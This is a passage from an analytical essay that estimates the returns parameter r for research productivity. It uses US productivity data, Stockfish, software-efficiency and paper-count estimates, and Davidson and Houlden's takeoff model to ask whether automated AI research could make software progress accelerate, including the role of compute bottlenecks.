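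If A is the stock of patents and λ is 1, r is 1 when patents per unit of effort are constant, as with constant gains in corn yields, and above 1 when patents per unit of effort are rising. This is the most optimistic interpretation of any evidence on the US economy, but it applies only if doubling the stock of patents doubles the quantity a modeller cares about. If the stock grows by 4% a year while productivity grows by 1%, an r of 1 for patents corresponds to an r of 0.25 for productivity.

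Asterisk's essay draws on an April 2025 version of the study, earlier than the current one, and concludes that the problem lies in markets rather than laboratories. It reports that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen, which it takes as a sign that companies earn less from equally good inventions. The fall could also mean that the average patented invention was itself less valuable.

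### How much the US data can show

These arguments all concern which inputs to use in the law of motion. Erdil and colleagues took Bloom and colleagues' US data as given and asked how precisely the data determine λ and β. They fitted a version of the law that allows for random variation to annual figures from 1948 to 2014.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
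| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| r, if λ is above zero | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The separate estimates of λ and β are very imprecise because productivity and research effort rose almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974. More effort speeds up progress and a higher level of technology slows it down, so when both rise together, the data mostly show the net effect. For example, a λ of 1 with a β of 4 predicts the same steady growth as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 2. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for separating the two parameters, the 67 years of data are only as informative as about three independent observations.

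The ratio is easier to estimate. The estimated r of 0.25 is close to the 0.27 obtained by dividing the growth rates over the same years. Its two-standard-error range is roughly 0.14 to 0.36, which includes Bloom and colleagues' 0.32 and is far below 1. This range accounts for random variation but not for the possibility that TFP or research effort is the wrong measure.

It also depends on assuming λ is above zero. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ came out negative in six of them, which would mean more research slows progress. They couldn't rule out a λ of zero by the usual statistical standard. They conclude that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity at all.

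Three observations' worth of information would rarely be enough to detect an effect of research, so this result doesn't show that there is none. But it does mean the belief in a positive λ comes from outside these data. It also strengthens a 2021 argument by Alexey Guzey and others that reasonable changes to the measure of effort change the results, especially for Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues knew effort was hard to measure. They left out the falling price of light because they couldn't identify all the research behind it, which ranged from generators to LEDs.

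In a takeoff model, uncertainty about λ and β matters even when r is well known. If a technology with the re-estimated exponents supplied its own research effort, each doubling would take about 17 times as long as the one before, compared with about four times as long using Bloom and colleagues' values.

### Which causes would apply to AI researchers

An estimate of r that is correct for human research could still be wrong for AI, because some causes of falling research productivity are specific to people. The table lists the main candidate causes and how r for AI researchers would compare with an estimate from human data.

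| Cause of the decline | Would it affect AI researchers? | r for AI, compared with the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have already made the easier discoveries | Yes | The same |
| Researchers need longer training | Much less | Higher |
| The research workforce is ageing | No | Higher |
| New recruits are less able on average | No | Higher |
| Larger teams need more coordination and duplicate work | Yes, perhaps more than people | Higher or lower |
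| Markets are slower to reward new ideas | Not within an AI company | Higher |

Longer training is part of what the economist Benjamin Jones called the "burden of knowledge" in 2009. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything. Jones found that inventors were making their first invention at older ages, and that teams were growing. People can specialise, but then a project needs more specialists. This effect is part of β in the law of motion, because it gets stronger as the technology advances.

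AI systems would largely avoid the burden of learning a growing body of knowledge. Every person has to learn a field from the beginning, but once a model has learned it, a company can run many copies that know the same things. The burden may not disappear entirely. If mastering more knowledge takes a larger model, each copy needs more computing power and the same chips can run fewer of them.

The decline in ability would also stop, because every copy of a model is equally able. Replacing a mixed workforce with copies of an excellent researcher would raise effective effort immediately, but only once, and wouldn't change r. However, if ability fell as the workforce grew in the past, economists have underestimated r, because true effort grew more slowly than the records show and each doubling achieved more than they thought. An ageing workforce would have a similar effect if older researchers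 are less productive.

Coordination is harder to predict. AI systems can exchange results almost instantly, but copies of one model may produce the same ideas and miss the same possibilities, so a million of them could duplicate more work than a million people with different educations. That would lower λ and therefore r.

Weak competition and slow adoption matter for the economy as a whole. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* uses Fort and colleagues' study to question whether large numbers of AI researchers would be enough to raise productivity growth. (Goldschlag, who co-wrote the study, works for the group.) But a software intelligence explosion doesn't need customers to adopt anything, because the AI company uses its own improvements. Estimates of r based on national productivity may therefore be too low for modeling such an explosion.

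Running out of easier discoveries would affect AI systems as much as people, because neither can repeat one-off gains such as removing duplicated training text. AI systems that are better researchers might find improvements that people would have missed, but the remaining problems would be just as hard.

Nobody has measured how much of the historical decline each cause explains, but estimates of β imply how much the human causes, those that don't apply to AI, would have to explain to bring r above 1. Bloom and colleagues' β for the US economy is 3.1 with λ at 1, so the human causes would have to account for more than two thirds of that β. A halving of researchers' average ability would account for a little under a fifth of the fall in research productivity. For corn, where β is between 4.5 and 7.2, the human causes would have to account for roughly 80% or more.

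## Estimating returns to AI research from paper counts, staff and compute

Bloom and colleagues did not study AI software, and their values of r range from 0.14 for corn to about 5 for chips. Measuring r directly in AI research avoids guessing which of these fields AI resembles, but good data on progress and effort are hard to get. AI companies publish little about how much research they do, so several of the best-known estimates rely on counts of scientific papers or the people who wrote them.

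Bibliometric data affect estimates of the returns parameter, r, through counts of papers or authors, not through disruption scores. These counts serve as a proxy for research effort, so the faster they have grown, the lower the estimate of r.

### Computer chess

The best data Erdil and colleagues found came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They had 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024, in Elo points, the chess rating scale. The Stockfish project has measured how many Elo points extra computing time adds. Erdil and colleagues treated a gain of about 99 points as equivalent to doubling the computing time, so a version that plays 99 points better on the same computer counts as twice as efficient.

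They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where Stockfish's contributors try out proposed changes. Because this counts tests rather than people, it also captures some of the computing power used in the research.

The fitted law of motion has a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). At these values, if Stockfish could supply its own research effort, each doubling of its efficiency would take about 6% longer than the last. But r is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so the data don't rule out acceleration. Unlike the US productivity data, they do show that research effort probably matters. If the number of tests had no effect on progress, evidence this strong would turn up only about four times in a thousand. Erdil and colleagues still consider the evidence weaker than they would like, partly because contributors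 may run more tests when improvements look easy to find.

Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55% a year) by that of the number of tests (23% a year) gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This estimate is badly misleading because it assumes steady growth, and Stockfish does not seem to have been growing steadily. With the fitted exponents, 23% annual growth in tests can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. On this model, the faster growth was temporary and would have slowed as the easier improvements ran out.

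### One growth rate and a count of authors

Few programs have records as detailed as Stockfish's. For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured research effort by the number of people listed in OpenAlex as having published on each subject. Two of the four, computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), belong to AI. The other two are SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under constraints such as a limited budget.

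The table gives their results. The growth rates for authors, compounded continuously, are the ones that the simple ratios imply.

| Software | Efficiency doubles every | Growth in authors per year | Simple ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 64% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 46% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
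| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 7% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

One growth rate is not enough to determine λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues used a Bayesian method. They started with deliberately vague assumptions, which put r between about 0.03 and 37.5 with 90% probability, and then updated them on the growth rate. This narrowed the range considerably. But most of the medians are close to the simple ratios, partly because the method treats steady growth in both series as the typical case. With one data point, they also could not test whether the law of motion fits. Epoch AI, where all three authors worked, therefore puts more weight on the Stockfish estimate.

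The median estimates of λ range from 1.3 to 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and attribute them to the lack of data. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either exponent alone.

The high value for SAT solvers depends on a particularly rough figure for progress. Erdil and colleagues derived that figure from the usual two-year doubling time of Moore's law and a study whose abstract reports that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware. If the efficiency of algorithms had doubled every four years, the simple ratio would fall from 4.2 to 2.1.

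The figures for AI are better documented, but the one for computer vision concerns the computation needed to train a system, and the one for reinforcement learning concerns the experience a system needs to learn. Neither shows how many more AI researchers the same chips could run, which is what A means in the simplest feedback loop.

The definition of the field also affects the result. A person counted as a computer vision author only if OpenAlex had tagged one of their papers with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Deep learning was still a small field in 2012, so the number of such authors grew quickly, nearly doubling each year at a continuously compounded rate of 64%. The number of people working on computer vision by any method probably grew much more slowly. If it grew by 32% a year, half the rate in the table, r would be about 2.9. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that they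 had no principled way to choose between narrow and broad definitions.

### Two estimates for language models

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by the number of papers in each field, reasoning that productive researchers publish more. For language models, they counted papers that OpenAlex tagged with both "natural language processing" and "deep learning".

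Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Chan and colleagues list the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, though they describe the input as unique authors rather than papers. The last interval must be for language models, since Ho and Whitfill report that the language-model interval lies above 1.

Ho and Whitfill then made a second estimate without using papers. They measured the effort of one company, OpenAI, from its spending on computing power and its number of staff. If K is computing power and L is labour, then under steady growth

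r = g_A / (ε_K · g_K + (1 − ε_K) · g_L)

Each g is a continuously compounded yearly growth rate. The symbol ε_K (epsilon) is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when computing power rises by 1%. In a competitive market, it should equal the share of the research budget spent on computing.

Ho and Whitfill used these values:

- Training efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1, which means that it tripled each year.
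- Spending on computing power grew at a rate of 1.3, or about 3.7-fold a year.
- The number of staff grew at a rate of 0.85, or about 2.3-fold a year.
- Computing made up about 67% of the research budget.

The result is

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Computing's share of the budget is a guess. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, which puts the share at 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their stock compensation and a wider range of research costs, raises it to about 75%. This changes r only slightly, from 0.99 with the lower share to 0.93 with the higher one. Measuring computing by spending is a bigger concern. If computing became cheaper, OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its spending, and r is lower than 0.96.

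For language models, counting papers gives an r of about 1.9, and measuring OpenAI's inputs gives about half that. The difference comes almost entirely from the measure of effort. If efficiency tripled each year, an r of 1.9 implies that the number of papers grew by roughly 58% a year, while OpenAI's combined inputs grew by about 115%. Neither estimate corrects for a fixed stock of computing power. Ho and Whitfill think that correction would bring both below 1.

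Neither measure covers all the research behind language models. OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies, and paper counts omit most of the research done inside OpenAI. The two results are better understood as what r would be if progress depended only on published research or only on one company's work.

### How a paper count can go wrong

A paper count affects the estimate of r only through its growth rate. If researchers always publish half of their work, the count misses half of their effort every year, but the estimate is still correct. The estimate goes wrong when the ratio of papers to effort changes.

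Suppose a technology improves by 35% a year and the number of papers about it also grows by 35% a year, so r appears to be 1. The table shows the true r if research effort actually grew at a different rate. The rates are hypothetical.

| What the paper count misses | True growth of effort | True r |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers spread their work over more, thinner papers | 20% | 1.75 |
| Useful ideas also come from fields that grow more slowly | 25% | 1.4 |
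| Companies publish a shrinking share of their research | 50% | 0.7 |
| Each researcher uses more computing power every year | 70% | 0.5 |

Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (arXiv, October 2026) reports that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". As a stopgap response to AI, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, but submissions still rose to 42,152 in October (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, November 2026).

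A doubling in two years is a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35% a year. If real research effort grew at only 20% a year over the same period, an estimate based on submissions would underestimate r by a factor of 35/20, or 1.75. Correcting an error that large could move a technology's estimated r from below the threshold to above it. The arXiv figures cover physics, mathematics and other subjects as well as AI, and they come from after the period that Erdil and colleagues studied, so they are a reason for caution about future estimates but don't show that the existing ones are wrong by this amount.

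Some of the extra papers probably represent real work. If an AI system designs and runs a useful experiment that its user would not have had time for, research effort has increased even though the number of people hasn't. Counting authors instead of papers would remove much of the distortion from thin papers, but it would miss the research that AI systems do. If arXiv's limit eventually reduces submissions, the paper count will fall without any change in effort.

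Paper counts are an awkward measure of research effort because papers are also a product of research. If the problems in a field become harder and each researcher publishes half as much, the number of papers falls by half even though effort hasn't changed. An analyst who used paper counts to measure effort would then underestimate the effort that progress required, and so overestimate r. Weighting papers by citations or disruption scores would make this worse, because the measure of effort would then also depend on how successful the research was.

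Ideas that cross between fields usually bias estimates of r downwards. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a neural network. Transformers use them, but the technique drew heavily on computer vision research, so a count of language papers leaves out much of the work behind it. Adding other fields raises the estimate only if they grew more slowly than the field already counted. Ho and Whitfill think the staff and computing power of universities have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies.

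The effect could be large. If half of the effort behind language models came from companies whose inputs grew by 115% a year, as OpenAI's did, and half from universities whose inputs grew by 30%, combined effort would have grown by about 73% a year. That would make r about 1.5 instead of 0.96. But Ho and Whitfill also point out that ideas from outside the leading companies may matter much less, because a method that works in a small university experiment may fail in a very large model. Including every paper on computer vision would add a lot of work unrelated to language models.

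Unpublished research has the opposite effect. If companies do a growing share of AI research and keep more of it secret, the published literature grows more slowly than the research does, and the estimate of r is too high. The gap between 58% growth in papers and 115% growth in OpenAI's inputs suggests that this bias could be substantial. But OpenAI was growing unusually fast, so the gap can't be used to measure the bias for the whole field.

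Paper counts also leave out the computing power that each researcher uses. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* estimates that research on two computer vision tasks depends notably more on capital than traditional research does. If computing power per researcher has been rising, an author count understates the growth of effort and overstates r. This bias applies directly to Erdil and colleagues' estimates for computer vision, and they acknowledge that experiments with more computing power may also have contributed to software progress.

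These errors bias r in different directions, and nobody has measured them well enough to estimate their combined effect. The 90% intervals don't account for them, because the Bayesian method treats the number of papers or authors as the correct measure of effort.

### How fast AI software improves

Uncertainty about progress is at least as important. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 of the yearly gain in AI efficiency range from less than twofold to about 60-fold, partly because they measure different kinds of progress.

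Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest estimate, a gain of about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay the same. This excludes gains from better data, which could account for much of the progress.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models rather than training them. For frontier models, the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year. To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, the study looked only at open models, which many companies can offer, to limit the effect of changes in competition. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it found a gain of about threefold a year. That estimate is closer to what a takeoff model needs than a figure for training efficiency.

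*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists an estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) of tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The result depends on subjective weights for different levels of capability. Catching up can also be easier than making the original advance, since a later developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

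The table puts each figure into Ho and Whitfill's formula and keeps their numbers for OpenAI's inputs.

| Source | Kind of progress | Yearly gain | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 0.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Training language models | 3-fold | 0.96 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3-fold | 0.96 |
| Epoch AI | The whole development process | 10-fold | 2.0 |
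| MIRI | Catching up with existing capability | 60-fold | 3.6 |

These values of r are not equally plausible, because the measures of progress and effort should cover the same research. MIRI's figure reflects work by every company that caught up, while OpenAI's inputs cover only one company. But the table shows that even precise measurements of staff and computing power would not settle whether r is above 1. With the tenfold figure, the same inputs that gave Ho and Whitfill an r of 0.96 give an r of about 2.

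Growing computing power creates another problem, because some algorithms become more useful in larger training runs. Suppose researchers invent a design that needs half as much computation as the old one in a small training run and a fiftieth as much in a very large one. As companies move from small runs to very large ones, measured efficiency rises 25-fold without any further discovery.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that something like this happened, from a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The study's cases include the switch from recurrent networks to Transformers. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the study found that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Chan and colleagues conclude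 that this would bias r upwards as a guide to a software intelligence explosion, in which computing power stays fixed.

The size of the bias depends on why the new methods favoured large models. Researchers may have looked for such methods because they expected computing power to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they might look for improvements that work at a fixed size and find more of them than the historical record suggests. Another bias runs in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates of r cover only the main training run, leaving out later training and the software that lets models use tools. If those improved quickly, A grew faster than the estimates assume and r is higher.

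### Direct measures from 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, estimates r for the leading AI companies without using paper counts. It assumes that efficiency, staff and computing power all tripled each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. Because the two inputs, staff and computing power, grew at the same rate, their shares of the budget don't affect r.

The calculation leaves out research effort by AI systems. The paper found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run models that do research, and assumes the amount was small when the growth in efficiency was measured. That has since changed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

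Even a small budget share matters when an input grows that quickly. A 100-fold rise in six months is a yearly growth rate of about 9.2. If this input made up 5% of research spending and the other 95% kept tripling each year, total effort would grow at a rate of about 1.5 instead of 1.1. If efficiency also kept tripling each year, r would be 0.73. But efficiency may have started to improve faster too, and the steady-growth shortcut is unreliable when effort accelerates this sharply.

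Newer figures on spending change the result less. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, r would be 0.91 at Anthropic's rate and 1.08 at OpenAI's. However, these figures include the cost of computing used to serve customers as well as for research.

Tests of AI capabilities have improved faster than data on research inputs. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that public models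 could reach 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

A doubling of METR's time horizons every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. Dividing that growth by the growth of research effort wouldn't measure returns to software research, because time horizons grow partly because companies use more computing power for training. The division also needs a figure for effort, which METR's tests don't provide. If a tenfold yearly gain took a threefold yearly increase in effort, the ratio of logarithmic growth rates would be about 2.1. If it took a 30-fold increase, because AI systems were doing much of the work, the ratio would be about 0.7.

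The units are also a problem. A model that can complete a 20-hour task might be worth ten models that can complete a 10-hour task, if the longer tasks are the ones that hold research back, or it might be worth hardly more than one. Erdil and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether to use a measured series, its logarithm or its exponential for A, and the choice changes r, as it does with transistor density.

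*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, each system designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent always ran them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

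The finding is relevant to compute bottlenecks because choosing experiments better produces more progress from the same chips. If AI systems learn as much from one experiment as people do from 2.3, a company that relies on them has increased its effective research effort without hiring anyone or buying more chips. This alone does not give r, because estimating r also requires measuring how much faster the company's software improved as a result. Leaving the gain out of the company's inputs would understate the growth of effort and make the estimate of r too high.

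*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* links a measure of capability to the feedback loop, but it has to take r from elsewhere. The measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. If r is 1, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, during a period in which Anthropic's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and according to the paper, the engineers' figure is very likely too high. The paper also predicts that the gain per point will rise as models improve.

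Experiments could measure the inputs more directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they improve the software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests also varying the amount of research labour, and using AI systems instead of people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

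Such an experiment would mainly measure λ, because it varies effort but starts from the same level of technology. To estimate β, researchers would have to repeat it on later generations of software and see how much less the same effort achieved.

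## How much takeoff forecasts change with the returns parameter

The value of r determines whether software progress accelerates, but a forecast also depends on how fast progress is when the acceleration begins and how far software can improve. In August 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a model for Forethought that combines all three. The model is a good test of how strongly evidence about diminishing returns affects a forecast, because they explain every step in their estimate of r, one of which draws on the work of Bloom and colleagues.

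### A model of progress after full automation

The simulation starts when an AI company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed from then on. Software, again written A, follows the law of motion, but research effort now combines cognitive labour L with the computing power C available for experiments:

E = L^α · C^(1−α)

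Labour grows in proportion to A. Because C is fixed, doubling the labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, where p = λα. So p takes the place of λ, and r becomes p/β. Each doubling time follows from the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

A doubling of software means any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers. The model has four inputs:

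- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once AI does all the research. It ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The starting value of r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the ceiling is how much more efficient software can become. It ranges from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and r falls steadily to zero along the way.
- The value of p is about 0.3 at the median, from an α of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6.

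The speed-up is small compared with the 900-fold increase in labour. In the model's equations, having 30 times as many researchers would raise the pace 2.8-fold, and having them think 30 times as fast would raise it another 5.5-fold, for a total speed-up of about 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because earlier AI systems may already have made the easier improvements.

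They ran the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In 57% of runs, at least three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates happened within one year, and in 18% of runs, at least ten years' worth did. They round these figures to about 60% and 20%, and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

A year of progress here includes gains from both software and computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has recently contributed half, so with computing power fixed, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement. They also assume that software has been doubling every three months, so six years' worth is 24 doublings. With the median speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The table shows how long all 24 would take if r stayed constant and p were 0.3.

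| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for three years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9% longer | 2.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 6 months |
| 1.7 | 8% shorter | 4 months |

With an r of 0.95 the 24 doublings would take about ten months, and with 1.05 about eight, so crossing the threshold at 1 changes the time only slightly over this distance. These times are somewhat too short, because in the full model r falls as software approaches its ceiling. The initial speed-up is enough to fit three years of progress into one, as long as progress doesn't slow much afterwards.

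Ten years of progress requires 80 doublings, which would take two and a half years at a constant pace. Fitting them into one year requires either an unusually large initial speed-up or sustained acceleration. Forecasts of extreme outcomes therefore depend on r much more than forecasts of moderate ones do.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five adjustments

Davidson and Houlden started from Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision and adjusted it five times.

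| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers can no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Returns get worse as software advances | 1.2 |

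The first and largest adjustment is for the better model a company can train when training efficiency doubles. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this improvement is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies of the old model, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settled on 2. The fraction 9/16 comes from two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double. Epoch AI found 9 months, and OpenAI found 16 months with a method that measures progress towards a fixed level of performance.

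In the last step, Davidson and Houlden draw on evidence from other fields. They observe that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, so software may come to resemble the average field. Their footnote cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues of cost trends in dozens of technologies, neither of which relies on disruption scores.

These two sources support lowering r but don't show by how much. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its ceiling and that r, starting from 1.7, falls by an equal amount with each one, or 0.17. They expected about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which gives a cut of 0.51. The cut would be the same if Bloom and colleagues had found research productivity falling twice as fast, because the calculation doesn't use the rate they measured.

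The assumed distance is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. At full automation, the ceiling is on average 11 orders of magnitude away. If software improves by three orders of magnitude before then, the ceiling must be 14 orders of magnitude away at the start, which is the distance used in a variant of the model that begins earlier. With that distance, the cut would be 0.36 and r would be about 1.3 instead of 1.2.

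On a logarithmic scale, cutting r from 1.7 to 1.2 covers about a fifth of the distance to Bloom and colleagues' r of 0.32 for the US economy. Going halfway would bring r down to about 0.7. National productivity and AI software have different units, so we can't use this comparison to determine the right size for the cut, but a modeller who expected software to become a typical field could easily justify a larger one.

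Davidson and Houlden also estimated r from efficiency alone, which avoids converting better capabilities into extra copies. They got a value between 1 and 2 and concluded that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But this estimate leaves out all three downward adjustments in the table. Applying them in the same proportions would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6, so the case for an r above 1 depends heavily on how many extra copies better capabilities are worth.

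### How the chance of acceleration responds

Davidson and Houlden express their uncertainty about r as a log-uniform distribution, which makes every equal percentage change within the range equally likely. The range extends from a third of the median to three times the median. If the median is m, then

chance that r exceeds one = ln(3m) / (2 ln 3)

At a median of 1.2, the chance of acceleration is 58%. (This is close to the 57% chance of three years of progress in one year, but that is a different event.) Without the last cut, the median would be 1.7 and the chance 74%. With a cut twice as large, the median would be 0.7 and the chance 34%. So how a modeller treats evidence from other fields can change whether acceleration is more likely than not.

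But other judgements in the chain affect the chance about as much as the last cut does. If better capabilities were worth 1.7 doublings instead of 2, and the last cut stayed at 30%, r would end at about 1.0 and the chance would be 51%. If they were worth 2.5 doublings, r would be 1.5 and the chance 68%. That difference of 17 percentage points comes from choosing between two rough estimates of a single number.

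In the variant that begins before full automation, Davidson and Houlden start with a higher r of 1.7, because the simulation itself covers the period in which returns get worse. They also let the benefits of automation build up over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 59%, almost the same as before, but the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to 32%. Part of this rise comes from the more distant ceiling rather than the higher r.

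Disruption scores can't be converted into a value of r, so they can't set the size of a cut like this. At most, they weakly indicate whether r is above or below one. Suppose a modeller thinks the reported decline in disruption would have a 60% chance of appearing if r for AI software is below one, and a 50% chance if r is above one. The decline is then 1.2 times as likely if r is below one. Dividing the starting odds of acceleration, 58 to 42, by 1.2 lowers its probability from 58% to about 54%.

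| How much likelier the evidence is if r is below one | Chance that r exceeds one, starting from 58% |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 54% |
| 2 times | 41% |
| 5 times | 22% |

The cut of 0.5 lowers the chance from 74% to 58%, the same effect as evidence that is about twice as likely if r is below one as if it is above one. For declining disruption to have that effect, a modeller would have to believe it is a far better guide to AI software than the ratio of 1.2 in this example implies.

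Ten independent findings of this strength would lower the chance from 58% to about 18%. But most disruption studies are not independent of each other, so ten of them may lower it only slightly more than one would.

### Compute bottlenecks

If research needs experiments, a company with a million AI researchers and no extra chips may leave most of them waiting for results. Estimates of r based on past data don't reflect this problem because computing power grew along with the number of researchers.

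Ho and Whitfill calculated a simple correction to the estimates of r. They used the same kind of equation for research effort as Davidson and Houlden, but estimated from OpenAI's spending that computing power has a weight of about two thirds and labour one third. When computing power is fixed, only labour can grow, so the exponent on research effort shrinks to about a third of its former value, as does every estimate of r. The highest estimate, 1.9 for language models, becomes about 0.6, and the 0.96 based on OpenAI's inputs becomes about 0.3.

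This correction still assumes that labour can partly replace computing power. How easily it can do so is called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). A more general equation for research effort is

E = [α · L^ρ + (1 − α) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this reduces to the simpler equation that both teams used. When σ is below 1, effort has an upper limit however much labour a company adds. The table uses Ho and Whitfill's weights and shows effort relative to its starting level, with computing power fixed.

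| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 1.25 | 32 | No limit |

Small differences in σ have very large effects. If σ is below 1, software progress can't keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, whatever the value of r, because research effort eventually stops growing while improvements keep getting harder.

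The data on σ are too poor to settle the matter. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls their findings inconclusive. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1 and call this an important assumption.

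AI researchers' guesses suggest a weaker bottleneck than OpenAI's budget does. In interviews for the *AI 2027* forecast, researchers said that with a tenth of the computing power they would make progress about 40% more slowly. If σ is 1, this implies that computing power has a weight of only about 0.22, and holding it fixed would reduce r by a little over a fifth. But the researchers were imagining a situation they had never worked in, while a budget share reflects actual spending.

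Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that better algorithms reduce the computation that experiments need. If an improvement halves that computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. In the equation, the effective value of C would then rise with A. If the computation needed per experiment fell as fast as software improved, the bottleneck would disappear and r would return to its uncorrected value. If it fell at half that rate (on a logarithmic scale), r would fall by a third instead of two thirds. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models would then be about 1.3, back above the threshold.

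The reply works best for small experiments. Davidson and Houlden argue that the most important experiments use about as much computing power as training a leading model. They use this to justify a modest cut, since past growth in computing power did not let companies run many more such experiments. But it also weakens the argument about experiments needing less computing power. If a company uses each gain in efficiency to train a better model on the same chips, a full-scale test of the next idea needs as much computing power as before.

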